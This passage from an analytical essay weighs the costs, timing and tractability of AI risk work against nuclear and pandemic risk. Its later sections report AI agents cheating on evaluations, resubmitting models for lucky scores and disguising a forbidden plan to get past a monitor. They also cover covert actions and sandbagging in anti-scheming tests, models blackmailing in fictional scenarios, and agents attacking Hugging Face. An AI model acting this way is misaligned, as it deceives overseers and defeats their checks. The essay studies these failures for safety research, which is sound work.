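Jones relies on this reasoning when he says that other existential risks would barely change his result. He would account for them by discounting the future slightly more, and he cites Ord to support the view that they are small. Ord's estimates for all risks except AI add up to about 9% for the century. Even if all of that risk came before the danger from AI, it would reduce the value of surviving AI by only about 9%, which is far smaller than the uncertainty about what spending achieves.

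But he considers only the chance of dying from something else. He leaves out the cost of preventing it, to which the 2015 argument still applies. Spending on AI risk leaves people with less to consume, so every further sacrifice hurts more. Under Jones's measure of welfare, giving up 1% of consumption makes the next dollar about 2% more painful to lose. Giving up 15.8% makes it 41% more painful, so a pandemic programme that was worth 1.3 times its cost before the AI spending would no longer be worth funding.

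Martin and Pindyck's *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (2020) adds deaths to the model. It combines economic disasters with pandemics that kill part of the population and leave the survivors' consumption unchanged. With fairly low estimates of both dangers, people would give up about 23% of consumption to eliminate economic disasters and 10% to eliminate pandemics. The two values still can't be added together. The simple rule from 2015 for choosing which catastrophes to prevent no longer works, so a government would have to compare every combination.

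Still, preventing every catastrophe is often right. In *Death and Destruction in the Economics of Catastrophes* (2017), slides from an earlier stage of Martin and Pindyck's work, preventing pandemics is worth 27% of consumption, preventing nuclear terrorism 15%, and preventing both 36%. Preventing each costs only 5%, so people should usually pay for both. Somebody survives in all of these models, so none of them shows directly how to choose between two extinction risks.

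The 2020 paper also gives a reason to distrust very large totals. At the usual value per life, the lives of all Americans are worth about $3,000 trillion, nearly four times the present value of the country's GDP over the next 40 years ($800 trillion). Martin and Pindyck conclude that adding up individual values, as Jones's method does, overstates what a society would pay when many lives are at stake.

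### What a separate calculation can settle

It is reasonable to weigh the costs and benefits of spending on AI risk separately from other risks for programmes of roughly the size that governments might fund soon. A programme costing $10 billion a year would take about 0.05% of American consumption, too little to affect what the country can afford to do about pandemics or nuclear war. At that size, the case for spending depends on how large the risk is and what the money achieves, and it doesn't rely on concern for future generations.

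Passing the test doesn't give AI priority, because the same method can justify spending on asteroids or pandemics, and a dollar might do more good there. If the request were for several per cent of GDP, a finance ministry would also have to consider it alongside every other large programme, because paying for one changes whether the others are worth their cost.

The method also counts only deaths, so a permanent AI takeover that most people survived would add nothing to the total unless someone put a separate value on it. Lashkari raises the same problem with mass unemployment and the concentration of political power. Anyone who thinks these outcomes are likely has a reason to spend more than the method would justify, but no agency has a standard price for these outcomes.

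## When should the work be done?

A programme to reduce AI risk could be worth its cost and still start too soon. If advanced AI were two centuries away, researchers today would be guessing at the problem, and people nearer the time could do the same work better.

### The objection that it is too early

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, gave the best-known version of the argument that it is too early to work on AI risk. In February 2015, he said in Splinter's *The case against killer robots* that he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. He said either might be a serious problem in hundreds of years, but he didn't know how to work productively on something so distant. He repeated the comparison in March 2016, according to Higginbotham's *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*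 (2016).

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a September 2019 interview, the economist agreed that AI would eventually deserve a lot of effort, but thought it was probably at least a century away. He argued that people would know more later, and would have more money if they saved it in the meantime. He asked his interviewers to imagine someone founding a field to study nuclear war in the year 1000, and said that a field is worth building only shortly before people need it.

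Hanson's argument depends on *lumpiness*, the share of progress that comes in a few big jumps. If one team's system might suddenly overtake everything else, nobody can tell when, so the only safe time to prepare is now. If progress comes in many small steps, as it does with most inventions, people will see problems while they can still fix them. In *Why not wait on AI risk?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson (2022) was puzzled that many people who reject the sudden jump still think the work is urgent.

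Ng's complaint that there was nothing to work on is out of date. Wiblin writes in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that by July 2026, AI systems could often complete programming tasks that would take a person 12 to 24 hours. Later that month the public learned of the break-in at Hugging Face, which gave investigators a real failure to study. Ng also doubted that existing methods lead to human-level AI, and that question is still open. He pointed out that translation systems had been trained on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime and still translated worse than people. Wiblin lists learning from few examples among the abilities current systems may still lack.

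Hanson's estimate of a century or more is now much harder to defend. In 2019 he said he would be very surprised if anyone with broad experience of AI thought it was nearly here. In March 2026 Christiano, who now works for the US government, wrote in a personal capacity that timelines of one to four years were consistent with existing trends. That is close to the view Hanson said would surprise him, though it isn't a prediction that AI will arrive that soon.

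His advice to save the money also depends on a long wait. At a real return of 3% a year, a fund grows to about 19 times its size in a century but by only a third in ten years.

The evidence on lumpiness fits his view better. Wiblin describes an index of 40 tests on which AI progress was roughly steady from 2022 to 2024, then faster but still steady. Anthropic's Mythos model, one of the biggest surprises of 2026, put progress about three months ahead of schedule. Progress could still be lumpier over the next few years. Wiblin thinks that if AI systems took over AI research, the pace might only double, or it might increase ten- or twentyfold.

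But gradual progress is a reason to wait only if transformative AI is far away. A field takes years to build, so if transformative AI might arrive within ten years, Hanson's own rule about fields implies that we should build this one now.

Hanson also worried that years of public alarm would teach people to ignore the warnings that mattered, and this worry remains. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo led the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, although his median forecast had moved to 2028 by the time it came out. In the discussion of *Broad Timelines*, an essay by Ord (2026), one reader expected the public to dismiss the scenario's authors once 2027 had passed. Another replied that people should hear about a serious danger even if it is less than 50% likely to come so soon. Cotton-Barratt, by contrast, thought that too few people may volunteer to prepare for unlikely dangers, because someone who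 spends twenty years preparing for a 1% chance will almost certainly look foolish afterwards.

### What to do first

In a 2014 article for the Global Priorities Project, Ord considers the timing of each kind of work against existential risk separately. His reason for delay is *nearsightedness*. Someone who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer might then learn that another risk mattered more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway. He thought specific research done in 2014 could easily be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

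Other considerations favour acting early:

- *Course setting* means finding out whether the effort is going in the right direction. A correction saves more if it comes before people have spent years on the wrong plan.
- *Self-improvement* covers training, better organisation and political influence, which people can use for longer if they acquire them sooner.
- *Growth* means increasing the labour available later. Ord thought an early hour spent recruiting might produce a hundred hours of work.
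- *Serial depth* is the number of stages that have to follow one another, like the storeys of a skyscraper. Extra workers at the end can't fully make up for a late start.

Ord recommended spending a decade on strategy, training and recruitment before doing most of the research on particular risks. Survey respondents had put the chance of roughly human-level AI at 50% by 2040, or by 2050 among the most prominent researchers, so he expected to have 25 to 35 years. He made an exception for early research that would show whether a risk was credible, or make the subject respectable enough to attract others.

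Parts of Ord's argument have held up well. The largest funder is now short of people rather than projects, so more recruitment in the 2010s would probably have helped. The change from game-playing agents to language models was also the kind of surprise that makes early technical work less useful. But his decade of preparation ended in 2024. If the shorter forecasts are right, there won't be decades left for the research he wanted to do later, and his own considerations now favour doing much of it immediately.

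Serial depth, the consideration Ord was least sure of, matters more when time is short. In a July 2026 interview with Wiblin, he described a disarmament effort in which one side sawed its weapons in half with a huge circular saw so that the other side's spy planes could see this. He said people think of such ideas only after working on a problem for a long time.

### Early AI and late AI

Cotton-Barratt's 2015 paper compared work aimed at two cases: roughly human-level AI arriving within 20 years, and arriving in the 50 years after that. For each case, the value of a little extra work is:

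*v = p × m*

*p* is the probability of facing the problem, and *m* is the chance that the extra work solves it. He assumed logarithmic returns, so *m* is inversely proportional to the total resources the problem will have received by the time people need the answer. *m* also depends on how well aimed today's work is, because of nearsightedness.

Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute guessed the inputs. Each figure compares early AI with late AI, and a figure above 1 favours work on early AI.

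| Input | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of facing the problem | 0.22 | 0.17–1.7 |
| How well aimed today's work is | 1.5 | 0.5–3 |
| Fewer resources in total by the deadline | 10 | 1.4–30 |
| Less work done so far | 3 | 1–10 |

Early AI seemed only 0.22 times as likely as late AI, but work on it would be 1.5 times as well targeted. Late AI would also receive ten times the resources, so each extra unit would matter less than it would for early AI. Multiplying these first three medians (0.22 × 1.5 × 10) gives 3.3, so work on early AI was about three times as valuable as work on late AI.

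This assumes that work done now has no effect on how much others do later. Cotton-Barratt's second model assumes the opposite extreme, that all work attracts more work and the total grows exponentially. Adding 1% to the total now therefore makes it 1% higher in every later year. With logarithmic returns, that 1% is worth the same whenever the deadline comes. The same effort is worth more on a problem that has received less work, because it adds a larger percentage to the total. The result is 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, so work on *late* AI is about one and a half times as valuable.

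Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two models. The inputs are also very uncertain. In the first model, their product ranges from 0.12 with all the lowest guesses to 153 with all the highest. He mainly concluded that neither case was so much more valuable that people could ignore the other.

However, the growth model comes close to favouring early AI. With its other input unchanged, it does so once *p* for early AI is more than a third of *p* for late AI, which means that early AI has over 25% of the combined probability. The 2015 median put this share at 18%. The threshold in the first model is only about 6%.

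Forecasts have since moved far beyond both thresholds. According to Ord, Kokotajlo's distribution gives transformative AI a 28% chance of arriving during the current US presidential term, 35% in the next term, 13% in the one after and 24% later. That makes a 76% chance of arrival before January 2037, which is close to the end of Cotton-Barratt's early period. With the other medians unchanged, early work would be about 48 times as valuable in the first model and 9.5 times in the second. Those medians are also out of date because funding has grown so much, so the direction of this result is more reliable than its size.

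A newer analysis, *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage?*, revisits the question for a world in which AI systems fully automate AI research in 2027, 2035 or 2045. It also considers how good the future would be if humanity avoided an AI takeover, which Cotton-Barratt left out. By its two sets of estimates, that future would be 29% or 54% better if automation came in 2035 rather than 2027, largely because a slower transition gives a small group less opportunity to seize power. Leaving aside which date is more likely, cutting takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 case would therefore do as much good as cutting it by roughly 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case.

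The analysis suggests that experienced researchers and policymakers can probably meet this condition, since they can start today. Funders may not, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two. They might do better to plan for dates nearer 2035, when they might also be able to pay for large numbers of AI researchers. The estimates are rough, and the analysis calls several of them "illegible guesses". Still, a funder and a researcher who agree about the forecasts have reason to plan for different years.

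Ord draws a similar lesson from the wide spread of forecasts. Someone who thinks a book has a one in five chance of appearing too late to matter should discount its value by only 20%. He thinks people working on AI already hedge strongly against its early arrival, and that slow projects such as founding organisations are still worthwhile. One reader disagreed, arguing that work for short timelines usually remains useful if AI arrives late, while work for long timelines is less useful if AI arrives early.

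### Risks that come once and risks that accumulate

Timelines also affect how AI compares with nuclear war. The risk of nuclear war adds up every year that the weapons exist, while AI takeover may be closer to a one-time risk during the transition to advanced AI. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* traces this distinction to Bostrom, who called the one-time kind *step* risk, and to Ord, who called it *transition* risk.

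Ord estimates the existential risk from nuclear war at 1 in 1,000 over a century, or about 0.001% a year. If transformative AI ended that risk, the total risk before AI arrived would be 0.01% over 10 years or 0.05% over 50. The table compares these totals with Ord's 10% estimate for AI.

| Transformative AI arrives in | Who expects roughly this | Nuclear risk until then | AI risk as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
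| 5 years | Kokotajlo's median | 0.005% | 2,000 |
| 10 years | The near end of what now counts as a long timeline | 0.01% | 1,000 |
| 25 years | The slowest of the industry views Wiblin describes | 0.025% | 400 |
| 50 years | Illustration only | 0.05% | 200 |
| 100 years | Hanson in 2019, at the earliest | 0.1% | 100 |

The multiples for early arrival are probably too low, because Ord's 10% assumes decades of safety work that wouldn't happen if advanced AI arrived early. A funder considering only these two risks and following the proportional rule would give nuclear war 1% of the funding if advanced AI were a century away, and 0.1% if it were a decade away.

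For a funder who wants to prevent the death of a tenth of humanity, whether AI or nuclear war is the larger risk can depend on when the AI transition happens. The superforecasters gave a 4% chance of a nuclear war that deadly by 2100, or about 0.05% a year. At that rate, the risk of nuclear war before the transition would exceed their 2.13% for AI only if the transition were more than about 40 years away.

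A short timeline reduces the value of some nuclear work more than others. Giving leaders more time to decide whether to launch could prevent a war next year, while a treaty that takes twenty years to negotiate might come too late. But the treaty could still be valuable even under Kokotajlo's forecast. If the 24% of cases after January 2037 were on average 50 years away, they would account for about four-fifths of the expected years of exposure to nuclear war.

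### Would AI end the other risks?

These totals stop when transformative AI arrives, which makes the big assumption that other risks end then. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) justifies this assumption for a superintelligent system that shares human aims, arguing that it would be powerful enough to remove every other danger. Transformative AI is a much lower standard, since it only has to change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. The industrial revolution didn't end war, and it led to far more destructive weapons.

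Even superintelligence might not end the nuclear threat, which would remain until governments gave up their warheads or lost the ability to use them. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage?* suggests that this could happen if one country gained a decisive advantage over all the others, or if several used AI to negotiate a stable division of power. The first possibility is itself dangerous, because a nuclear state that saw a rival about to gain such an advantage would have a reason to attack before the rival gained it.

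Suppose transformative AI arrives in 10 years. The total existential risk from nuclear war over the next 50 years is then 0.01% if AI ends that risk, 0.03% if it halves the annual risk, 0.05% if it changes nothing, and 0.09% if it doubles the annual risk. Even 0.09% is less than a hundredth of Ord's 10% for AI, so the assumption about AI's effect on nuclear risk hardly affects which existential risk is larger on his numbers. But it has a large effect on whether slow work to prevent nuclear war is worth starting, because in three of the four cases most of the danger comes after AI arrives.

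### What a delay would cost

If superintelligence would remove the other risks, postponing it would leave humanity exposed to them for longer. McAleese weighs this added exposure against the extra time for safety research. He guesses that superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that making it safe would take about 50 years of steady progress. On these guesses, each year of delay cuts AI risk by one percentage point. Using Ord's figures, he puts the continuing risks, mainly nuclear war and environmental damage, at about 0.003% a year. A year's delay would therefore remove around 300 times as much risk as it adds.

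McAleese says humanity could wait a thousand years without accumulating much continuing risk. By his own figures, the wait would add about 3% risk, and the last 950 years would add almost no safety.

The other one-time risks are a stronger argument against delay. A new technology such as synthetic biology might arrive before there is a safe superintelligence to help with it. McAleese adds up Ord's estimates for engineered pandemics and other dangers from future technology, and gets about 8% for the century, close to the 10% for AI. If that 8% were spread evenly, it would be about 0.08 percentage points a year. Delay would then reduce total risk if each year of it cut AI risk by more than about 0.09 points.

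His guess of one point a year is well above that threshold. So is a more cautious estimate of 0.2 points a year, which assumes that AI risk starts at 10% and takes 50 years to remove. The gain would be too small if the work took 150 years or if extra years soon stopped helping. Nobody has measured how fast safety research reduces the risk, so the case for delay depends on a number as uncertain as the risk itself.

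Existential risks other than AI would not necessarily arrive at a steady rate. McAleese would prefer to slow every dangerous technology and speed up the protective ones, which would give AI safety more time without bringing the other risks closer. He accepts that countries might find this hard to coordinate, especially after a war. A delay could also make AI more dangerous if chips kept improving while the leading developers waited, because more groups could then afford to build superintelligence, including some too small to have a safety team.

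*Are short AI timelines really higher leverage?* also considers a political disadvantage of delay. It estimates that a future without AI takeover would be 55–90% better if automation came in 2035 rather than 2045, mainly because authoritarian governments, especially China's, would have more influence over AI by 2045. On this view, a delay could be an improvement if it lasted several years but a mistake if it lasted two decades.

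All of this assumes the goal is to minimise existential risk. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) considers only the interests of people alive today, and compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. Everyone now living will die eventually, and superintelligence might greatly extend their lives. In an invented example, a person has 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,000 if she survives its arrival. With a 50% chance of survival, she would still have 500 years on average. Waiting also means that more people die before superintelligence arrives.

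Bostrom finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting on these terms. Under many of his assumptions, the best plan is to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. In a note to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says that he did not consider which timing would minimise existential risk, and that such factors would matter to an overall judgement. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström says that the acceleration Bostrom mostly supports is abhorrent in present circumstances.

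The disagreement is partly about whose interests matter. If future generations matter as much as people alive now, a delay of a few decades does little harm compared with the loss of everyone who might have lived later. Someone who cares only about living to see the benefits has reason to accept a much greater risk.

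## Can a dedicated programme reduce AI risk, and can it do harm?

Even well-timed AI safety research may not help. Researchers may work on problems that have little to do with the real danger, or make AI more useful and so bring the danger closer. A small field can also persuade governments to do something harmful. Some of these criticisms, if true, would be reasons to have no dedicated AI safety research at all, while others are only reasons to choose different projects, funders or employers.

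### Results on present systems

Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception, worked with OpenAI to try to train a model not to take covert actions, such as hiding relevant information from a user or deliberately doing badly on a test. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) describes how they gave OpenAI's o3 model written principles against such actions and trained it to reason about those principles before acting. Across 26 evaluations that differed from the training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%.

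That is about a thirtyfold reduction, but a model that met 1,000 such situations would still act covertly about four times. The researchers designed the situations to tempt the model, so ordinary work should contain far fewer of them. A more serious doubt is that the model often noticed it was being tested. The more aware of this it was, the better it behaved, so part of the improvement may have come from that awareness. The study didn't address deceptive alignment, where good behaviour in training hides other goals.

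*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports that AI agents can now do some of this research themselves. The study came from Anthropic, and the agents in its main experiments ran on the company's Claude Opus 4.8 model. It covered ten known failures, including deception, giving in to harmful requests, and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). For each failure, five agents read a literature survey, proposed training methods, tried them on a small open model and shared their results. They had up to 48 hours, and each attempt got about 30 minutes of training on one chip.

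The agents had to improve the model on three to five tests of the same failure at once. Their score on each test was the share of the remaining gap they closed, so raising a model from 60% to 80% scored one half. The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, so agents couldn't succeed by fixing one test and ignoring another. If an agent closed half the gap on two of three tests and none of it on the other, the ordinary average would be one third, but the geometric mean would be zero. Chen and colleagues also threw out any method that made the model clearly worse at maths, general knowledge or following instructions.

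For all ten failures, the leading method also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing kept working on models up to 4.7 times as large. When the agents practised on only one test, the improvement didn't carry over.

Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 researchers who had worked on AI safety for two and a half years on average. Each researcher had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and together they covered seven of the ten failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Each agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for each researcher. The comparison favoured the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' best score was also the highest of roughly 150 scores, so luck inflated it.

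The agents relied on earlier human work. Nearly all their methods against sycophancy built on a technique published in 2023. In a trial without the literature review, the share of the sycophancy gap they closed fell from 29% to 21%. That was a single run, so it is only weak evidence that older safety research made the new work easier.

Simpler remedies are less effective. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports that changing an AI agent's instructions usually cuts unsafe behaviour by only 5–10%. In several of the benchmarks it reviews, agents recognised an action as unsafe and took it anyway.

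### From present systems to stronger ones

These experiments all concern failures that people have already identified and can measure. Nobody knows how much of AI risk comes from such failures. Preventing nine-tenths of them would cut total AI risk by 18% if they account for a fifth of it, but by less than 2% if they account for a fiftieth.

The most realistic part of the Anthropic study used an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet had most of the company's usual alignment training. A slightly weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, spent about 60 hours creating training data for it and tried over 50 solutions. The best one used about 2,400 examples and scored 65% on an audit covering the ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. So a weaker model can do much of the work of correcting a stronger one, at least for faults the audit can find. But the two models scored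 156 and 158 on a common index of AI capability, so the result is little evidence about a much wider gap, such as the one between people and a superintelligent system. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the improvements last after a lot of further training on other tasks.

A monitoring system caught the automated researchers cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance. In others, it wrote training data that imitated the tests, or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the system that reviewed its proposals. None of the methods reported in the study came from these 39 attempts.

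The monitor relied partly on the agents' written reasoning. One agent, for example, wrote that resubmitting was "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". An agent that wanted to hide its intentions wouldn't write that down, and the check wouldn't work at all on a model that reasoned in a form people couldn't read. Chen and colleagues say their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and suggest training future agents so that their reasoning reveals more of what they are doing.

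The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows that good test results don't guarantee safe conduct. OpenAI had taken part in the anti-scheming study the year before, but its agents still attacked Hugging Face's systems. The study tested an older model and mostly covered other kinds of behaviour, so the incident doesn't prove that the training failed. But a leading company's use of the available safety methods didn't prevent a serious incident.

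Some dangerous failures may have no test yet because they are new or too rare in weaker models. Others may appear only after an agent has worked on a task for days. A researcher can try hundreds of versions of a method if each test takes 30 minutes, but not if each takes a week. Chen and colleagues worry that safety could therefore improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

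There is good evidence that researchers can make known faults rarer in present systems, but almost none about how much another $100 million would reduce the chance of catastrophe, which a funder comparing AI with pandemics needs to know. That gap weakens any confident claim that AI risk is tractable. It is a poor argument for ending dedicated research, because somebody has to look for the faults that have no test yet, and automated researchers need an existing score to work on.

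### Making AI more useful

The usual example of safety research that may have sped up AI is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Researchers developed it to teach AI systems goals that are hard to write as rules. A model produces several answers to the same request, and people choose the one they prefer. Developers train a second system, the reward model, to predict those choices, then train the original model to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

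If the reward model gives answer A a score of *a* and answer B a score of *b*, the standard formula is:

*chance that a person prefers A = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))*

Equal scores mean a 50% chance. A lead of one point raises it to 73%, and a lead of two points to 88%.

People like answers that are clear, correct and useful as well as honest and harmless, so training a model on their preferences makes it a better product as well as a safer one. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained this way, had a version with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF* reports that this version performed as well as a model with 175 billion. The comparison was based on which model's answers people preferred, so it doesn't show that the small model knew as much.

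In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defended his work between 2017 and 2020 on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A critic in the comments pointed to ChatGPT, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF. The critic guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as an extra $10 billion of research investment, by starting a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's value. Christiano answered that a version trained simply to imitate good conversations would have had a very similar effect. He also thought others would have developed RLHF once it became commercially important, and that safety researchers were too small a part of the field to account for much of its progress.

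His reply is persuasive about the long run, because others would eventually have discovered such a useful method. But the work may still have brought advanced AI forward by some months. The harm would depend on how much safer AI becomes with each extra year of preparation. On the cautious estimate given earlier, 0.2 percentage points a year, bringing AI forward by a month adds about 0.017 points of risk. Research that caused a month's acceleration would still be worthwhile if it removed more than one six-hundredth of a 10% risk. If it brought AI forward by a whole year, and a year of preparation were worth one point, as McAleese guessed, it would have to remove a tenth of the risk.

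A programme can't easily avoid this problem by choosing methods that make AI less useful, because companies are less likely to adopt them. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) discusses this as the "safety tax", the extra complexity and lost capability that come with a safety method. The method it proposes adds synthetic text to a model's early training data and has only a marginal effect on general abilities. An ideal method would have no safety tax and give the developer no commercial advantage, but there may not be many of those. The capability check in the Anthropic study disqualified methods that made a model less capable but had no rule against methods that made it more capable.

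Christiano himself said that research on RLHF isn't automatically good, and that alignment researchers should work on real alignment problems. Testing models for dangerous abilities or protecting them from theft does much less to attract customers than RLHF did. The objection is therefore mainly a reason to choose projects carefully and keep some safety research outside the companies that profit from more capable systems. It would count against the whole field only if nearly all useful safety work also made AI much more capable.

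### Safety scores that rise with capability

People working on a project can't always tell whether it improves safety or just capability. *Safetywashing*, by Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), is named for the practice of presenting a gain in capability as progress on safety. Several of the team worked at the Center for AI Safety, so this criticism came from inside the dedicated field.

They began with 12 tests of general ability, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. From the results they calculated a single capability score for each of 26 chat models, weighting the tests to separate the models as much as possible. This score captured about 71% of the variation in the results. They then checked whether the models that ranked highest on capability also ranked highest on various safety tests. A correlation of 1 would mean the two rankings were identical, and −1 that one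 was the reverse of the other.

| Safety test | What the model has to do | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understand long passages (used in research on supervising stronger AI) | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognise everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoid common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Give answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treat groups equally in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
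| MACHIAVELLI | Avoid harmful behaviour in text-based games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Avoid repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

By comparison, tests of general ability had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. The first four safety tests therefore correlated with general ability at least as strongly as ordinary capability tests do. A company could raise its scores on them by training a larger model and call the result safety progress. More capable models did worse on the last two tests.

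The choice of measure can change the answer. Calibration is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, so a well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it is 70% sure. One common measure of calibration, the Brier score, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy because it also rewards a model for being right. A measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of only 0.20.

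These correlations show that some popular tests can't distinguish the two kinds of progress, not that safety research speeds up AI. A property with a high correlation can still be important, since a model that misunderstands moral questions could be dangerous. But if ordinary development is already fixing a problem, a safety funder should probably spend the money elsewhere.

Newer studies have found similar problems and additional ones. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) ran 53 models on 56 tests and analysed the 48 tests that gave usable rankings. Tests presented as measuring the same safety property often differed on which models were best. Rankings on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with rankings on capability tests than with one another. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the correlation with capability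 was negative, so more capable models tended to do worse. These patterns held for models released before and after October 2024.

One of their examples is BBQ, a test of social bias. A question might say that Maria and John often go to the gym together and ask which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might one that reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ tracked reasoning tests more closely than other tests of bias. BBQ is often the only bias test whose results companies report when they release a new model.

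Tests of AI agents also have flaws. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines R-Judge, a test in which a model reads records of an agent's actions and decides whether they were unsafe. A program that always answers "unsafe" would score 0.69, beating five of the 21 models tested. The paper also found that models with more general knowledge tended to behave worse in fictional scenarios where they could blackmail someone or leak information, with a correlation of −0.44.

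That figure should be treated with caution because the scenarios were invented and Wang and colleagues ran each model only once. They had also seen an apparent trade-off between two other safety tests, with a correlation of −0.64 among seven models, disappear when they included 18, which shows how easily small samples mislead. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* describes several other reports of more capable models being riskier, but calls the evidence preliminary.

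Part of the difficulty is that a safety test involves a judgement about harm. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gives the example of GPT-5, which might count as less safe than the older GPT-2 simply because it knows enough to help someone design a weapon. That would not mean GPT-2's developers had been better at safety. A fairer test of a safety method compares the same model with and without it, as the Anthropic study did.

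If more capable models behave worse in some ways, ordinary progress won't fix those problems, which strengthens the case for dedicated research. Targeted training can help. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) reports that safety fine-tuning reduced agents' vulnerability substantially more than a general rise in capability would predict.

### Help for the wrong people

A method that makes a system do exactly what its operator wants also works for a malicious operator. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that some alignment techniques therefore plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. It recommends looking for methods that prevent an AI takeover without giving anyone fine control over the system's behaviour, and asks researchers to state how bad actors could use each new technique.

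*Position* (2026) gives a similar warning about censorship. The training that stops a model from explaining how to build a bomb could also let a government stop the model from discussing a massacre. The paper still opposes ending alignment research, because poorly aligned systems already hurt people and would be more dangerous with greater autonomy. The danger of misuse also depends on who controls the models, which technical researchers can't settle alone.

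The field's writing about AI risk might also do harm. According to *Alignment Pretraining*, what people write about AI can become self-fulfilling when models learn from it. Stories and essays about hostile machines could make hostile behaviour a little more likely. This is hardly a reason to stop discussing the danger, because developers can respond by changing the training data, for instance by adding examples of AI systems that behave well.

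### Remedies that cause damage

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) worry about what existential risk researchers tell governments to do. They use the term *response risk* for the danger that a recommended remedy does more harm than good. If officials believe that humanity's survival is at stake, they can justify almost any measure, and powers granted in an emergency often outlast it.

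Their main historical example is the nuclear threat, which the United States used to justify much greater official secrecy and letting the president order a nuclear attack alone. They also cite a study of natural disasters in which governments that used more emergency powers had more deaths, even after allowing for the severity and size of each disaster. Causation could partly run the other way, because a government may turn to such powers when its response is already going badly.

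They single out one discussion from within the field, in which Bostrom imagines a world where some new technology lets almost anyone cause mass destruction. One remedy he considered was for everyone to wear a device with cameras and microphones, so that officials could watch for dangerous activity and send in the police. Bostrom meant this for extreme cases, but a government might use it in less extreme ones to monitor its opponents.

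Cremer and Kemp object that Ord ranked AI as the largest existential risk but recommended research on building it safely, rather than delaying or stopping it. They blame an assumption that technology will advance whatever anyone does. As a counterexample, they cite the 1976 treaty that banned using weather modification as a weapon, which seems to have curtailed further research. The treaty is a weak precedent for AI, because states gave up much less by signing it than they would by restricting AI. The objection also applies less to the field than it used to, since Yudkowsky and Soares now want an international halt to developing superintelligence.

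A halt has response risks too. To enforce one, governments might need to track advanced chips, inspect data centres and punish people who trained forbidden models. A badly designed agreement could give a few states control of the most powerful systems. Cremer and Kemp's argument is therefore a reason to examine how each proposal could go wrong before recommending it, not a reason to prefer bans to research or the reverse. A dedicated institute could do this work as well as anyone.

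### Who belongs to the field

Cremer and Kemp think response risk is high partly because the field is unrepresentative. They say its founding ideas combine the beliefs that humanity should use technology to become something better than human, that the best future contains the greatest total wellbeing, and that effects on the very distant future usually matter most. They call this combination the "techno-utopian approach" and think few people hold it. Under that approach, a world that lived peacefully for a billion years without much new technology would be an existential catastrophe.

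"Democratising Risk" proposes separating the scientific study of catastrophes from the question of which futures are valuable, bringing a wider range of people into the field, and having assemblies of ordinary citizens review its recommendations. It relies partly on theory and computer simulations showing that a varied group of problem-solvers can be more accurate than a uniform group of individually better ones. These results don't show that a citizens' assembly would estimate AI risk better than specialists. The case for asking citizens is stronger when the question is which risks are worth taking, because that depends on values and citizens would bear the consequences.

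Some of their evidence is indirect. Their survey of people who want to enhance humanity found that 90% of respondents were men, but it dates from 2007 and didn't sample AI safety researchers. Much AI safety work also no longer depends on the beliefs they criticise. For example, Jones's calculation of how much to spend on AI risk counts only people alive today, and a researcher can study deceptive models without any view about distant generations.

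They also criticised the study of existential risk in general, including work that compares nuclear war, pandemics and AI. Moving AI researchers into a combined institute wouldn't make them more representative if the same universities and donors supplied its staff and money. The move might help if the institute also employed arms-control negotiators, disaster planners and public-health officials, but a dedicated AI programme could recruit them too.

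### Funders and employers

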